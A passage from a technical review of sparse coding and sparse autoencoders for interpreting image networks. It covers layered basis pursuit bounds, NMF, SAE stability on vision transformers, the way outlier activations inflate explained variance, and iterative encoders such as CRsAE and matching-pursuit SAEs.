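where m and M are the smallest and largest non-zero weights in the code, ignoring sign, and ε is the error in the layer's input. Unequal weights make the condition harder to meet because a strong atom can raise the score of a false copy above that of a weak true one, as happened with A and B. In that example μ = ½ and m/M = ⅓, so even without noise the limit is 0.83, while the local count is 2.

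Even when the condition holds, the weights are not exact. The bound on the error after layer i is

εᵢ = √p · (εᵢ₋₁ + μ(s − 1)M + β),

where p is the largest number of non-zero entries in any patch of the code that one atom of the next dictionary would cover. The terms in brackets are the error from the layer below, the interference between overlapping atoms, and the shrinkage due to the threshold. Together they limit the error of a single entry, and the factor √p converts this into a limit for a whole patch. With four non-zero entries in a patch, the inherited error can double at each layer, before the other two terms add to it. Those two remain even if the signal has no noise.

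The theorem describes a network slightly different from an ordinary CNN. The network uses a two-sided threshold, which keeps large negative scores as well as large positive ones, and it has no pooling, the step in which many CNNs merge neighbouring positions.

Layered basis pursuit removes some of these weaknesses by solving the full L1 problem at each layer. Without noise, it recovers every code exactly under the condition for uniqueness, however unequal their weights are. With noise, the error bound still grows by a factor of 7.5√p per layer, or 15 if p is four. When ISTA solves the L1 problems, each layer becomes a series of convolutions with shared weights, and an ordinary forward pass is the special case of one step. Papyan and colleagues note that this design resembles residual networks, whose layers add their output to their input, although the two are not identical.

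The experiments used synthetic signals with a single atom per layer. In three-layer tests without noise, layered basis pursuit made no errors. Thresholding always selected the right entries, but its weights were least accurate in the deeper layers. With noise and two layers, basis pursuit was no better than soft thresholding until its penalty was tuned by hand. In a five-layer test with very unequal weights, thresholding failed but basis pursuit still found the right entries. The atoms in the deeper layers had a coherence of 0.0043, which allows a local count of up to 115, and the actual counts never exceeded 8. A trained layer with hundreds of overlapping filters is a much harder case.

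*Convergence Analysis for Deep Sparse Coding via Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Feng and Zhou, 2024) extends the model to dictionaries that need not be convolutional and removes a factor of four from an earlier bound on the squared error. Its layer-by-layer bound still grows with depth. The paper also derives bounds that compare a deep code directly with a much earlier layer, so the error need not accumulate over the layers between them, but these bounds depend on the coherence of the combined dictionary. Finally, it constructs CNNs that compute the codes with exponentially decreasing error, though ordinary training may not produce such networks.

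### Are activations already a sparse code?

In the layered model, Z₁ is both a code for X and a signal that D₂ decomposes. This makes two claims about a real network easy to confuse. The first is that its activations are already a sparse code, so each channel records one atom and can be read directly. The second is that the activations are a signal that researchers should decompose with a further dictionary. SAEs depend on the second claim. ReLU's equivalence to thresholding does not establish that claim, nor does it make SAEs unnecessary.

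Superposition is a reason not to read the channels directly, since it leaves too few channels for each feature to have its own. InceptionV1, a CNN with ReLUs, is the kind of network the theory describes, and it has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. A rotation could also produce such a neuron without superposition, but its channel would still not correspond to one feature. The theorems don't rule this out, since a code can be sparse and unique even if every atom mixes unrelated things.

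The layered model also takes its dictionary for the current activations from the next layer's filters, whereas an SAE learns its own atoms, which need not match any of the network's filters. If a trained network fit the layered model, we could approximately rebuild a layer's input by summing copies of the layer's filters, placed and scaled according to its output. Training a classifier does not reward this, because the network only has to predict the label and may discard everything else.

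Papyan and colleagues write in their 2018 review that models are "almost always wrong" and can only be tested for how well they fit. The synthetic signals in the 2016 paper fit the model by design, so they cannot show whether a trained network fits it.

### Building sparse coding into a layer

Another option is to change the network so that its layers actually compute sparse codes. Dai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*, replaced convolutions in ResNets, a standard family of residual image classifiers, with a layer that treats its input as the signal and outputs the code that minimises the convolutional L1 objective. The atoms are the layer's parameters, learned by backpropagation from image labels. The network computes the code with two steps of FISTA. These only approximate the minimum, but they use only ordinary convolutions and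 thresholds, so standard software can run them.

In most experiments they replaced only the first convolution, so the sparse code describes the picture rather than hidden activations. They also trained versions with every convolution replaced. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small pictures with 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has about a million larger pictures in 1,000 classes. The last two columns give memory use and speed during training on ImageNet.

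| ResNet-18 version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Memory | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutions | 95.54% | 77.82% | 68.98% | 24.1 GB | 2,100 |
| Sparse coding in first layer | 95.20% | 78.31% | 69.47% | 37.6 GB | 1,800 |
| Sparse coding in every layer | 95.18% | 78.16% | 69.37% | 121.9 GB | 490 |

Accuracy hardly changes, and the same is true of the larger ResNet-34. But with sparse coding in every layer, ResNet-18 needs about five times as much memory and trains at less than a quarter of the speed. An earlier sparse coding network, which coded overlapping patches separately, was much slower still, at 51 images per second.

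Robustness to noise improved more clearly. On CIFAR-10 pictures with added Gaussian noise, averaged over five noise levels, ResNet-18 classified 44.4% correctly and the version with a sparse first layer 50.6%. Dai and colleagues then raised the penalty weight λ at test time, so that the layer treated more of its input as noise, and accuracy rose to 64.9%. The ordinary ResNet had no comparable adjustment. They chose λ by adding noise to training pictures and learning how the best value depended on the reconstruction error, which requires knowing the type of noise in advance, though not its strength.

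They also tested adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to a picture calculated to cause errors. Under one attack, accuracy was 0.01% for ResNet-18 and 0.11% for the sparse version. Tuning λ raised the sparse version's accuracy to 35.2%, but they had computed the attack against the network with its original λ. The result is weak evidence of security because an attacker who knew the new value might do much better.

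The claim that these networks are easier to interpret has less support. Dai and colleagues displayed the 64 atoms of the first layer as small colour patches. For deeper layers, they placed copies of each layer's atoms according to the code, and repeated this layer by layer down to the pixels. On five pictures, the early layers retained fine detail and the deep ones only blurred outlines. This shows roughly how much of the picture a layer's code retains, but not what any single deep atom represents. The procedure also omits the network's operations between dictionaries, such as normalisation.

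The codes were not very sparse either. On CIFAR-10, 52% of the entries in the sparse layer's output were zero. If that layer has 64 atoms, as the ImageNet version does, about 31 are active at each pixel, which has only three input values. The codes are far too dense for the stability theorems that motivated the design to apply.

### Sparse features for galaxies

A network can also have a sparse layer without reconstructing anything. Wu (2025), in *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 to predict physical properties of galaxies from images, with a TopK step just before the final linear layer. The network averages each of its 512 channels over all positions before this step, so each galaxy has one code with four active features, and the prediction is a weighted sum of them. The TopK step adds almost no computation.

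One task was to predict a galaxy's metallicity, here the amount of oxygen relative to hydrogen in its gas. A model with just two features had a typical error of 0.087 dex (a factor of about 1.22), compared with 0.085 dex for an ordinary CNN in earlier work. One feature responds to red, face-on galaxies with bright cores and raises the prediction, while the other responds to blue, edge-on discs and lowers it. Wu traces the edge-on feature partly to a bias in the data. The survey's optical fibres collect more light from a disc's metal-poor outskirts when it is edge-on, so these galaxies appear to contain less metal than they do.

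Seeing this bias in a prediction is useful, but these features are not much like the rare, specific ones that SAEs are meant to find. The two metallicity features are active in 99.6% and 87.9% of galaxies. In a separate network that predicts the brightness of four spectral lines, eight features account for 99.99% of the variance. The networks seem to have compressed their task into a few continuous scales and to make little use of most of the 512 channels. A few scales may be enough for galaxies, whose properties vary smoothly, but a model that has to recognise thousands of distinct things would need more.

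Wu compared these features with the principal components of an ordinary CNN's last layer, the directions along which its activations vary most. Two components gave a metallicity error of 0.175 dex, about twice that of two sparse features. For spectral lines, eight components were almost as good as eight sparse features. The advantage of sparsity over simple compression therefore depends on the task. Wu inferred what each feature means from the galaxies that activate it most, but did not test those interpretations separately.

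### Networks that are already trained

Both designs require further training, which produces a different network. Wu started from an existing ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet but then updated its weights for 20 passes through the galaxy data. Even if every feature in the new network is clear, those features may not explain how an ordinary network works.

Wu compared the TopK network with Zoobot, a CNN that predicts how volunteers describe the shapes of galaxies. The version of Zoobot Wu tested has the same architecture except for the TopK step. A linear model using all 512 of Zoobot's features explained only 25% and 11% of the variance in the two metallicity features. The different training tasks may account for much of the gap, but the result shows that two networks with the same architecture and subject do not necessarily learn the same features. To explain an existing model, researchers therefore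 have to fit a dictionary to that model's own activations.

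## Image networks decomposed one position at a time

Most dictionaries fitted to image networks have atoms of extent one, so they treat the activation vector at each position separately. This is simple and takes little compute, so a convolutional dictionary has to give better results to justify its added complexity and compute.

### Factorising feature maps

Before SAEs, a common method was non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). It flattens the height × width × channels tensor into a matrix A, with one row per position and one column per channel. It then looks for two matrices without negative entries whose product is close to A:

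A ≈ ZD, with Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0.

This is the earlier formula x ≈ Dz with the vectors written as rows. Each row of D is an atom, and each row of Z is the code for one position. Each column of Z, reshaped into the grid, is the code map of one atom.

Suppose a layer has a 2 × 2 grid and three channels. With the atoms (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1), NMF can reproduce these activations exactly:

| Position | Activation vector | Code, atom 1 | Code, atom 2 |
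|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (2, 4, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Top right | (1, 3, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | (0, 3, 3) | 0 | 3 |

The first atom is active along the top of the grid and the second down the right side. They overlap at the top right, where their contributions add.

No other pair of atoms works here, apart from reordering or rescaling these two. Any replacement must be a mixture a(1, 2, 0) + b(0, 1, 1) = (a, 2a + b, b), which has a negative entry if a or b is negative. If both are positive, the atom contains some of each pattern. It then cannot help build the top-left vector, which contains only the first pattern, because nothing can be subtracted. Real activations are rarely this simple, and NMF can then produce different atoms from different starting points.

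NMF also has trouble with large dictionaries. With as many atoms as channels, it can use each channel as an atom and copy the activations into the code without error. The plain NMF objective therefore doesn't favor the overcomplete dictionaries that superposition calls for. NMF needs either few atoms or an added sparsity penalty.

Early applications used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to summarise single pictures. In *Explaining Distributed Neural Activations via Unsupervised Learning*, Kolouri, Martin and Hoffmann (2017) used a variant called elastic NMF to find a picture's salient regions from a trained CNN's responses to it. They then clustered the activation patterns from these regions and reported that the patterns contained high-level features that could be used to classify images.

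In *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018) studied a small CNN that distinguishes two types of white blood cell. They factorised one cell's activations in the 32-channel second convolutional layer into six groups of neurons, using a method that Olah and colleagues had published the same year. For each group they displayed the code map and a synthetic image optimised to activate the group strongly. Six groups are easier to look at than 32 channels, but Webb and colleagues did not measure what any group contributed to the classification.

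### What flattening discards

If we shuffle the rows of the example matrix, the rows of the code move with them and the atoms stay the same. The same is true if we shuffle the 784 positions of a 28 × 28 grid. We record where each vector came from when we flatten the grid, so we can fold the codes back into maps, but NMF doesn't use information about which positions were neighbours.

An atom of extent one can still describe more than a tiny part of a picture, such as an ear or a wheel, because the layers below have already combined information from many pixels into each activation vector. However, it cannot describe an arrangement that spans several cells of the layer's own grid.

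### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

SAEs remove NMF's limit on the number of atoms but flatten the tensor in the same way. Liv Gorton's 2024 study, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied them to the network's first five main convolutional layers, with two to eight times as many atoms as channels. Gorton sampled ten positions from each training image, favoring those with large activations because most positions, such as those on plain backgrounds, produce small ones. Training made about 500 passes through the shuffled vectors, processing 5 billion in total.

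On a 28 × 28 grid, ten positions are little more than 1% of the total. It is possible to use so few only because each atom covers a single position. Fitting 3 × 3 atoms would also require the neighbours of each sampled position.

Gorton concentrated on curve detectors, perhaps the best understood neurons in the network. Earlier research had found ten in layer mixed3b, each responding most to curves of a particular orientation, with gaps between some of the preferred orientations. The SAE's features included close matches to the known neurons and additional curve detectors that filled several of the gaps.

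Photographs are a poor test of such a claim because clear curves are rare in them and aren't labeled with orientation or radius. Gorton therefore measured the features' responses to artificial curves, varying both properties systematically. The responses showed directly which orientations each feature preferred, and that some of these orientations had no dedicated neuron.

To check what else the features might respond to, Gorton divided each feature's range from zero to its highest activation into ten equal intervals and sampled pictures from each. The strongest examples alone can be misleading, since a feature may respond to curves when it is highly active and to something unrelated when it is weakly active. Gorton also generated images that maximised each feature. None of these tests shows that later layers use the new curve features. Showing that would require changing the features and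 measuring the effect on the network.

The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into separate features. One neuron in mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and the SAE has one feature for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur. Neuron 359 responds to curves in two very different orientations. It mainly contributes to three features, two of which are ordinary curve detectors, while the third still responds to both orientations.

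Gorton suspected that this third feature was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with a higher L1 penalty. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-curve features grew. This is consistent with an error, but it also shows that the result depends on the penalty the experimenter chooses.

The dictionaries for mixed3a and mixed3b covered only part of each layer. Both layers run convolutions of several sizes in parallel branches, and Gorton used only the 3 × 3 branch of mixed3a and the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b, assuming that each feature would stay within one branch. A later SAE trained on all of mixed3b contradicted this assumption, as even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its weight on the 5 × 5 branch, and many features were spread across several branches. Curve detectors were among the most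 concentrated, so the assumption suited them better than most features. Gorton calls the study a very early report and presents its features as examples. It gives no reconstruction figures, so it does not show how much of the activations the dictionaries captured.

### What one position can record about a curve

If the rim of a plate crosses 20 cells of the grid, a position-wise dictionary needs at least 20 code entries to represent it, one or more per cell, as with the edge in the earlier example. A person looking at the code maps may see a ring, but no single entry represents the whole ring.

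A convolutional atom of 3 × 3 cells could represent a short arc whose orientation changes slightly from one cell to the next. About seven such arcs would cover the rim. The saving could be real because neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the picture, so they partly encode the same piece of the curve.

However, longer atoms are more specific. InceptionV1's curve detectors respond to a wide range of radii, so one direction in channel space can represent the rims of both small and large plates. Over three cells, a small plate's rim turns more than a large plate's, so the two may need different atoms. Irregular outlines would need still more. A convolutional dictionary therefore uses fewer code entries per curve but probably more atoms, and the trade-off depends on how much the curves in real pictures vary. Gorton's experiments do not test this trade-off.

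### Stability on the patch grids of vision transformers

More recent work studies vision transformers, especially DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without labels. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the older methods and SAEs as the same factorisation, A ≈ ZD, under different constraints. K-means allows one active atom per position, principal component analysis requires the atoms to be perpendicular, NMF forbids negative numbers, and an SAE computes sparse codes with an encoder.

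Transformer activations can be negative, so Fel and colleagues used two variants of NMF. Semi-NMF allows negative numbers in the atoms, and convex NMF builds them from the data vectors. The training set had about 1.28 million images, each with a 14 × 14 grid of patches, so each pass covered over 250 million vectors.

They also trained each method four times with different random seeds and compared the dictionaries. Their stability score pairs the atoms of two runs as favourably as possible and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs, so identical dictionaries score 1. These are the results for DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms:

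| Method | FVE | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.839 | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 0.895 | 0.542 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.674 | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 0.555 | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.893 | 0.927 |

The SAEs explain much more of the variance than NMF, but their atoms change more from run to run. Fel and colleagues take a score near 0.5 to mean that roughly half the atoms recur and half are new. But the score is an average, so it would also be about 0.5 if every atom were 60° from its partner.

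The last row shows their remedy. An archetypal SAE requires each atom to be a weighted average of real activations. In practice, each atom is a weighted average of 32,000 cluster centres that K-means finds in advance. The relaxed version lets each atom move a limited distance from such an average. It appears to combine the stability of NMF with the reconstruction quality of a TopK SAE.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute most of that stability to how the atoms are initialised. Each atom starts at a cluster centre, and the centres are the same in every run, so two archetypal dictionaries are identical before training begins. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison started from different random atoms.

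To separate the two effects, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same cluster centres as its starting atoms. On DINOv2 patches from rabbit pictures, the average distance between matched atoms (one minus their cosine similarity) was 0.433 with random starts, 0.243 for the archetypal SAE, and 0.068 for the ordinary SAE with the shared start. The archetypal constraint was therefore unnecessary for the stability, and it lowered the FVE from 0.570 to 0.542.

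They also started archetypal SAEs from different random atoms, though only on the language model Pythia-160m. After 50 million tokens, the distance between runs was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs, so the runs converged more slowly with the constraint. The constraint may still help elsewhere, since the DINOv2 test used a single class of pictures and neither test varied the main settings. But if two runs agree because they started from the same atoms, their agreement is little evidence that the data determine the atoms.

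Agreement between independently initialized runs is more informative. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic activations from known atoms and found a correlation of 0.90 between how well a method's runs agreed and how well it recovered those atoms. On two vision and two language models, replacing the encoder with FISTA during training improved the agreement of dictionaries by 17.6% and of codes by 35.9% over the average of six SAEs, one of which uses matching pursuit. All these methods code each position separately.

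### Why a high FVE can mislead

Reconstruction quality varies widely across vision transformers. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports results for SAEs on twelve image encoders, with about 30 active atoms per token. The FVE was 0.785 for DeiT3-B, 0.961 for DINOv2-B and 0.970 for SigLIP2-B.

These figures partly reflect a few tokens with unusually large activations. Many vision transformers reuse some background patches to store information about the whole image, and the activation vectors at those patches become very long. These outliers contribute heavily to the variance, and SAEs reconstruct them almost perfectly. In DINOv2-B, the unexplained share of variance was 0.1% for the outliers and 3.9% for all tokens. Cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of vectors, can rank the models differently. DeiT3-S had about three times as much unexplained variance as DINOv2-B, but the average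 cosine similarity between its activations and their reconstructions was higher (0.941 compared with 0.911).

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, calculate how far an SAE's unexplained variance can understate its error outside a dominant direction. If one direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost exactly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. They tested this on language models, including Qwen-2.5-7B, where one direction holds about 99.9% of the variance. Their SAEs for that model left 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside that direction.

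The usual way to prevent outliers in vision transformers is to add registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and can hold the global information instead. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that explained variance for DINOv2-small is higher with registers (0.809) than without them.

A comparison with a convolutional dictionary would face the same problem. Suppose one direction held 95% of the variance, and a position-wise SAE reconstructed it exactly but missed 30% of the remaining variance. The total FVE would be 0.985. If longer atoms removed a third of the error, the FVE would rise only to 0.99, so a substantial improvement would look negligible. Reporting the error outside that direction separately would avoid this.

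### Spatial patterns in the code maps

Position-wise codes can still reveal much spatial structure. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an archetypal SAE with 32,000 atoms on a DINOv2 model with registers. Each image gave 261 tokens: 256 patches, four registers and one summary token. They stacked the tokens from all images into one matrix, allowed eight active atoms per token, and obtained an FVE above 0.88. They then put the codes back on the patch grid to see where each atom was active.

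Some atoms followed the outlines of objects, including all 50 of the atoms that mattered most for segmentation, the task of assigning each pixel to an object or region. Three other atoms were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom of the picture. Fel and colleagues also found that the tokens of one picture form a smooth, low-dimensional set in activation space, even after they removed position information.

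The researchers observed all these patterns after training. The training objective did not favour an unbroken outline over scattered patches, and the SAE received no information about which tokens were neighbours. The patterns come from DINOv2 and the pictures, so they are reasonable evidence of spatial structure to model.

Not all of these patterns need longer atoms, though. A convolutional atom could shorten the code for an outline, as with the rim of the plate. An atom that is active throughout the left half of every picture already has a simple channel direction, and the redundancy is in its code map. If its strength is uniform there, the map is the product of a row profile and a column profile, so the low-rank codes described earlier would suit it better.

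Fel and colleagues' "Elsewhere" atoms would be harder for either model. For several classes, including rabbits, one of the three most important atoms was active on patches around the animal but not on the animal. When they masked the animal, the atom's activity in the surrounding patches disappeared, so it did not simply detect background. Attention lets every patch in a transformer receive information from every other patch, at any distance. An atom covering 3 × 3 patches could not connect a distant patch of grass to the rabbit, and a larger atom would have to match an outline that changes from picture to picture.

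## Computing the code in one pass or by repeated steps

A standard SAE computes its code in one pass. The example with atoms A and B showed that a single set of scores can favour a false copy when atoms overlap. Position-wise atoms overlap only in their channel directions, but convolutional atoms also overlap with shifted copies of themselves. The pattern (1, 2, 1), scaled to unit length, has an inner product of 0.67 with the same pattern one position later. A one-pass encoder for a convolutional dictionary therefore has more chances to pick the wrong copy. Repeated steps can correct such errors, but they take more computation and can introduce new ones.

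### Winner-take-all autoencoders

In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) trained convolutional autoencoders on images. The encoder learned to predict the code in one pass, and was usually a stack of ReLU convolutions with small filters, such as 5 × 5 pixels. The decoder was a convolutional dictionary: a single linear layer that placed copies of larger atoms, such as 11 × 11 pixels, according to the code maps.

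Without a strong constraint on the code, such an autoencoder learns nothing useful. Makhzani and Frey trained one with 16 atoms on photographs of house numbers, randomly deleting 20% of the input and half of the code during training. Each atom had room for many positions but shrank to a single bright pixel, so the code became 16 copies of the picture.

They prevented this with two rules. Spatial sparsity keeps the largest entry in each code map and sets the rest to zero, so each atom occurs at most once per picture. Lifetime sparsity then keeps only the largest few of an atom's remaining entries across the batch. If these entries are 0.9, 3.2, 0.4 and 2.1 in a batch of four pictures, a lifetime sparsity of 25% keeps only the 3.2, and the atom is off in the other three pictures. With 128 atoms and a lifetime sparsity of 5%, a picture has 6.4 nonzero entries on average. TopK limits the number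 of atoms per vector, BatchTopK limits the total for the batch, and lifetime sparsity limits how often each atom is used.

On handwritten digits, spatial sparsity alone produced small local filters that contributed to every picture. Adding a lifetime sparsity of 20% produced filters that were used less often and were more useful for classification. At 5%, the filters became too specialised to divide the digits into sensible parts. On patches of ImageNet photographs, spatial and lifetime sparsity together produced detectors for corners, circles and blobs.

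Lifetime sparsity also prevents dead atoms, since every atom keeps some entries in each batch and training continues to update it. But it assumes that all atoms are about equally common. At a rate of 5%, an atom for something that appears in one picture in ten thousand would still have to be active in five pictures out of every hundred. Under spatial sparsity, if a photograph shows a fence with twenty identical posts, an atom for a post can account for only one of them during training. Both restrictions suit single digits and small patches better than whole photographs.

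After training, Makhzani and Frey switched both rules off and used the plain ReLU output, so the final code was denser than the one used to learn the atoms. They judged the features by the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on them. On CIFAR-10, 64 atoms gave an accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 62.3% for a k-means method trained on separate patches. With 256 atoms the gap narrowed to 72.3% against 70.2%, and with 4,000 atoms k-means reached 79.6%. One likely reason is that patch-based methods use many atoms for shifted copies of the same edge, which matters less when there are plenty of atoms.

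### A second dictionary on the first one's maps

Makhzani and Frey then trained a second autoencoder on the first one's feature maps. For handwritten digits, the first autoencoder produced a 10 × 10 × 128 tensor after pooling. The second learned 2,048 filters, each covering 3 × 3 cells and all 128 channels. Because of the pooling, each filter draws on about 17 × 17 of the image's 28 × 28 pixels. The second autoencoder is a convolutional model with an extent above one, fitted to activations instead of pixels.

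| Classification accuracy | One autoencoder | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.36% | 99.52% | – |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 88.5% | 93.1% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |

The gains suggest that combinations of neighbouring cells carry information that a linear classifier cannot extract from the first maps alone. Some of the improvement may come from having more features, since on CIFAR-10 the first autoencoder had 256 maps and the second had 1,024. A second autoencoder with single-cell filters would have separated the two effects, but Makhzani and Frey did not report one.

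The experiment also differs from interpreting an existing network, because the feature maps always came from another winner-take-all autoencoder that Makhzani and Frey had trained to produce useful features. They did not examine what the second set of filters revealed about the first network, or how much of its activations the filters could rebuild. The results show, more modestly, that training atoms of this kind on feature maps is practical.

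### Competition between atoms

Kim, Onweller and colleagues (2020) directly compared one-pass and iterated codes in *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding*. They fitted two convolutional dictionaries, each with 128 atoms of 16 × 16 pixels, to 1,000 images of charts and graphs. One model computed its code with the locally competitive algorithm, in which each atom's activity builds up according to how well the atom matches the image. Once that activity passes a threshold, the atom suppresses others in proportion to their overlap with it. The other model was a one-pass convolutional autoencoder.

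On one patch, the iterated code used five of the 128 atoms, while all 128 filters of the autoencoder responded. In the autoencoder, a filter that looked like a red line and one that looked like a blue line gave nearly identical response maps. The matching atoms in the iterated code responded only where their own pattern occurred. However, a winner-take-all rule or a TopK step would also have set most of the autoencoder's filter responses to zero, so the comparison is stronger evidence for sparsity than for iteration.

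### An encoder made of 200 steps

Tolooshams, Dey and Ba (2018), in *Scalable Convolutional Dictionary Learning with Constrained Recurrent Sparse Auto-encoders*, removed the encoder's separate weights. Their autoencoder, CRsAE, computes the code by running FISTA with the current atoms. They unrolled the algorithm, which means that they wrote each repetition as one layer of a network. Training then works as follows:

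1. Run about 200 steps of FISTA, starting from an empty code.
2. Rebuild the signal by placing the atoms according to the final code.
3. Compute the squared error, and follow its gradient back through the decoder and all 200 steps to the atoms.
4. Adjust the atoms, keeping their lengths at one or less.

The L1 penalty appears only in the soft thresholds inside the encoder. Every layer uses the same atoms, so three atoms of length 45 require 135 trainable numbers.

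Makhzani and Frey had found that tying the encoder to the decoder made their convolutional autoencoders generalise worse. The two results need not conflict, because repeating the computation for 200 steps can correct errors due to overlap that remain when a tied encoder runs only once.

To test whether CRsAE finds the right atoms, Tolooshams and colleagues simulated signals whose atoms they knew. The signals were 18-second recordings of three neurons from four electrodes. Each neuron fired about 30 times a second, adding a 45-sample waveform to the recording each time. Waveforms from different neurons had correlations as high as 0.455 and could overlap in time. A window of 3,000 samples contained nine waveforms on average.

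They measured the error of a learned atom by

√(1 − c²),

where c is its inner product with the true waveform after scaling both to unit length. The error is 0 if the shapes match, apart from sign, and 1 if they are at right angles. In one of the best simulations, with a signal about 40 times as powerful as the noise, the errors fell to almost zero. Training on 700 windows took about an hour on a GPU.

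The comparison method was an autoencoder based on a design by Sreter and Giryes, with three steps of ISTA in the encoder and a decoder with its own weights. It started from distorted copies of the true waveforms, with errors of 0.4 to 0.5. Its reconstruction error became small, but its atoms did not converge to the true waveforms.

Tolooshams and colleagues attribute their success to both the shared atoms and the large number of steps. The competing method lacked both, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. The number of steps probably matters a great deal for smooth waveforms. FISTA could use a step size of 1 if all atom copies were at right angles, but the shifted copies in this problem overlapped so much that Tolooshams and colleagues used 1/26.

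### Why a low error does not identify the atoms

A decoder with its own weights can compensate for a poor encoder. Suppose the encoder turns each true event into two weaker entries at neighbouring positions. Training can reshape the atom so that the two copies add up to nearly the true waveform. The reconstruction error falls, but neither the atom nor its position is correct. The single-pixel atoms of Makhzani and Frey are an extreme case, since they can rebuild a picture perfectly without describing anything in it.

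The same problem occurs in position-wise SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on synthetic activations with 100 channels, built from 3,200 known directions with 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the correct number of atoms and L0. Three types, including BatchTopK, explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. TopK recovered them nearly perfectly when all directions were equally likely to be active. A one-pass encoder can therefore recover the true directions, but the other three types' failures were hard to detect from explained variance.

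The chosen sparsity can also distort the atoms. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that when L0, the number of nonzero entries in the code, is too low and features are correlated, an SAE mixes those features into the same atom. This happens even if the true directions are all at right angles, where one pass with the correct atoms would be enough to compute the code. Training would still favor mixing features at too low an L0 even with a better algorithm for computing the code.

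### Matching pursuit as an SAE encoder

Matching pursuit can also replace the encoder of a position-wise SAE. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) and its companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), call the result MP-SAE. The encoder takes the activation vector at a single position and subtracts the offset b to get the initial residual. At each step, it scores the unit-length atoms against the residual, chooses the one with the largest positive score, and subtracts that atom's contribution. The convolutional version described earlier ignores the sign of the scores. The encoder stops after a fixed number of steps or when the residual is small enough.

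The encoder uses the decoder's atoms, so the MP-SAE has about half as many parameters as an ordinary SAE. Training again backpropagates the squared error through the steps.

Each step lowers the squared error by the square of the weight it adds. After a step, the residual is orthogonal to the atom just chosen, but not necessarily to earlier ones. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that in practice it is often nearly orthogonal to the earlier ones too. An atom that overlaps strongly with one already chosen therefore gets a low score unless it explains something new.

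### Features with parents and children

This property should help with hierarchical features, such as "animal" and "dog", where "dog" occurs only when "animal" does. *From Flat to Hierarchical* tests this on synthetic vectors with 20 channels and 20 known directions. Eleven directions are at the top level, and three of these have three children each. A child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Each vector contains 1.36 active directions on average.

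When all the directions were at right angles, a basic ReLU SAE and a BatchTopK SAE both showed feature absorption, in which the atom for a child also contains its parent's direction. Both identified the correct active features but underestimated the parent's weight whenever a child was active. A Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to reconstruct the input from the first few atoms as well as from all of them, sometimes avoided absorption, but its atoms for siblings had negative overlaps that the true directions did not have. The MP-SAE recovered the dictionary and the codes exactly.

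Absorption can make a code sparser because one mixed atom can replace two entries with one. Suppose the parent is (1, 0), the child is (0, 1), and both have a weight of 1.5. A single atom halfway between them fits the vector perfectly. But the weights in the test varied independently. If they are 1.6 and 1.3, the mixed atom leaves a residual of (0.15, −0.15), which positive copies of the mixed atom and the parent cannot remove. Separate parent and child atoms leave no residual after two steps. This probably helps the MP-SAE, which could keep taking steps until the length of the residual fell below 0.05. The other SAEs had to keep to the true average of 1.36 entries, so the test compared stopping rules as well as encoders.

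The experiment then increased the correlation between directions at the same level of the hierarchy. At a correlation of 0.3, the MP-SAE still recovered everything. At 0.6, it only partly recovered the overlaps. At 0.9, it kept parents and children separate but lost most of the similarity between siblings, and all the SAEs did worse. These tests used 20 directions in 20 channels, so none of them involved superposition, which large dictionaries are intended to handle.

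### Results on digits and image networks

Costa and colleagues trained MP-SAEs directly on handwritten digits and compared them with four one-pass SAEs: ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK. With 1,000 atoms, the MP-SAE had lower error at every sparsity they tried. With ten active atoms, its error kept falling as they enlarged the dictionary, while the other SAEs stopped improving.

The order in which it chose atoms was also informative. In early steps it tended to choose atoms that resembled whole digits and had large weights, and in later steps it added pen strokes. For a picture of a zero with an extra stroke inside, two atoms were enough to give the overall shape. A one-pass code has no such order, although its atoms can be sorted by weight.

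The MP-SAEs explained more of the variance in activations from four image encoders, including DINOv2 and CLIP, than one-pass SAEs did at comparable sparsity. All the dictionaries had 25 times as many atoms as channels. The MP-SAEs' atoms overlapped more with one another than the other SAEs' atoms did, but the atoms active on the same input overlapped less. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports one training run for each combination of network and sparsity, so it does not measure variation between runs.

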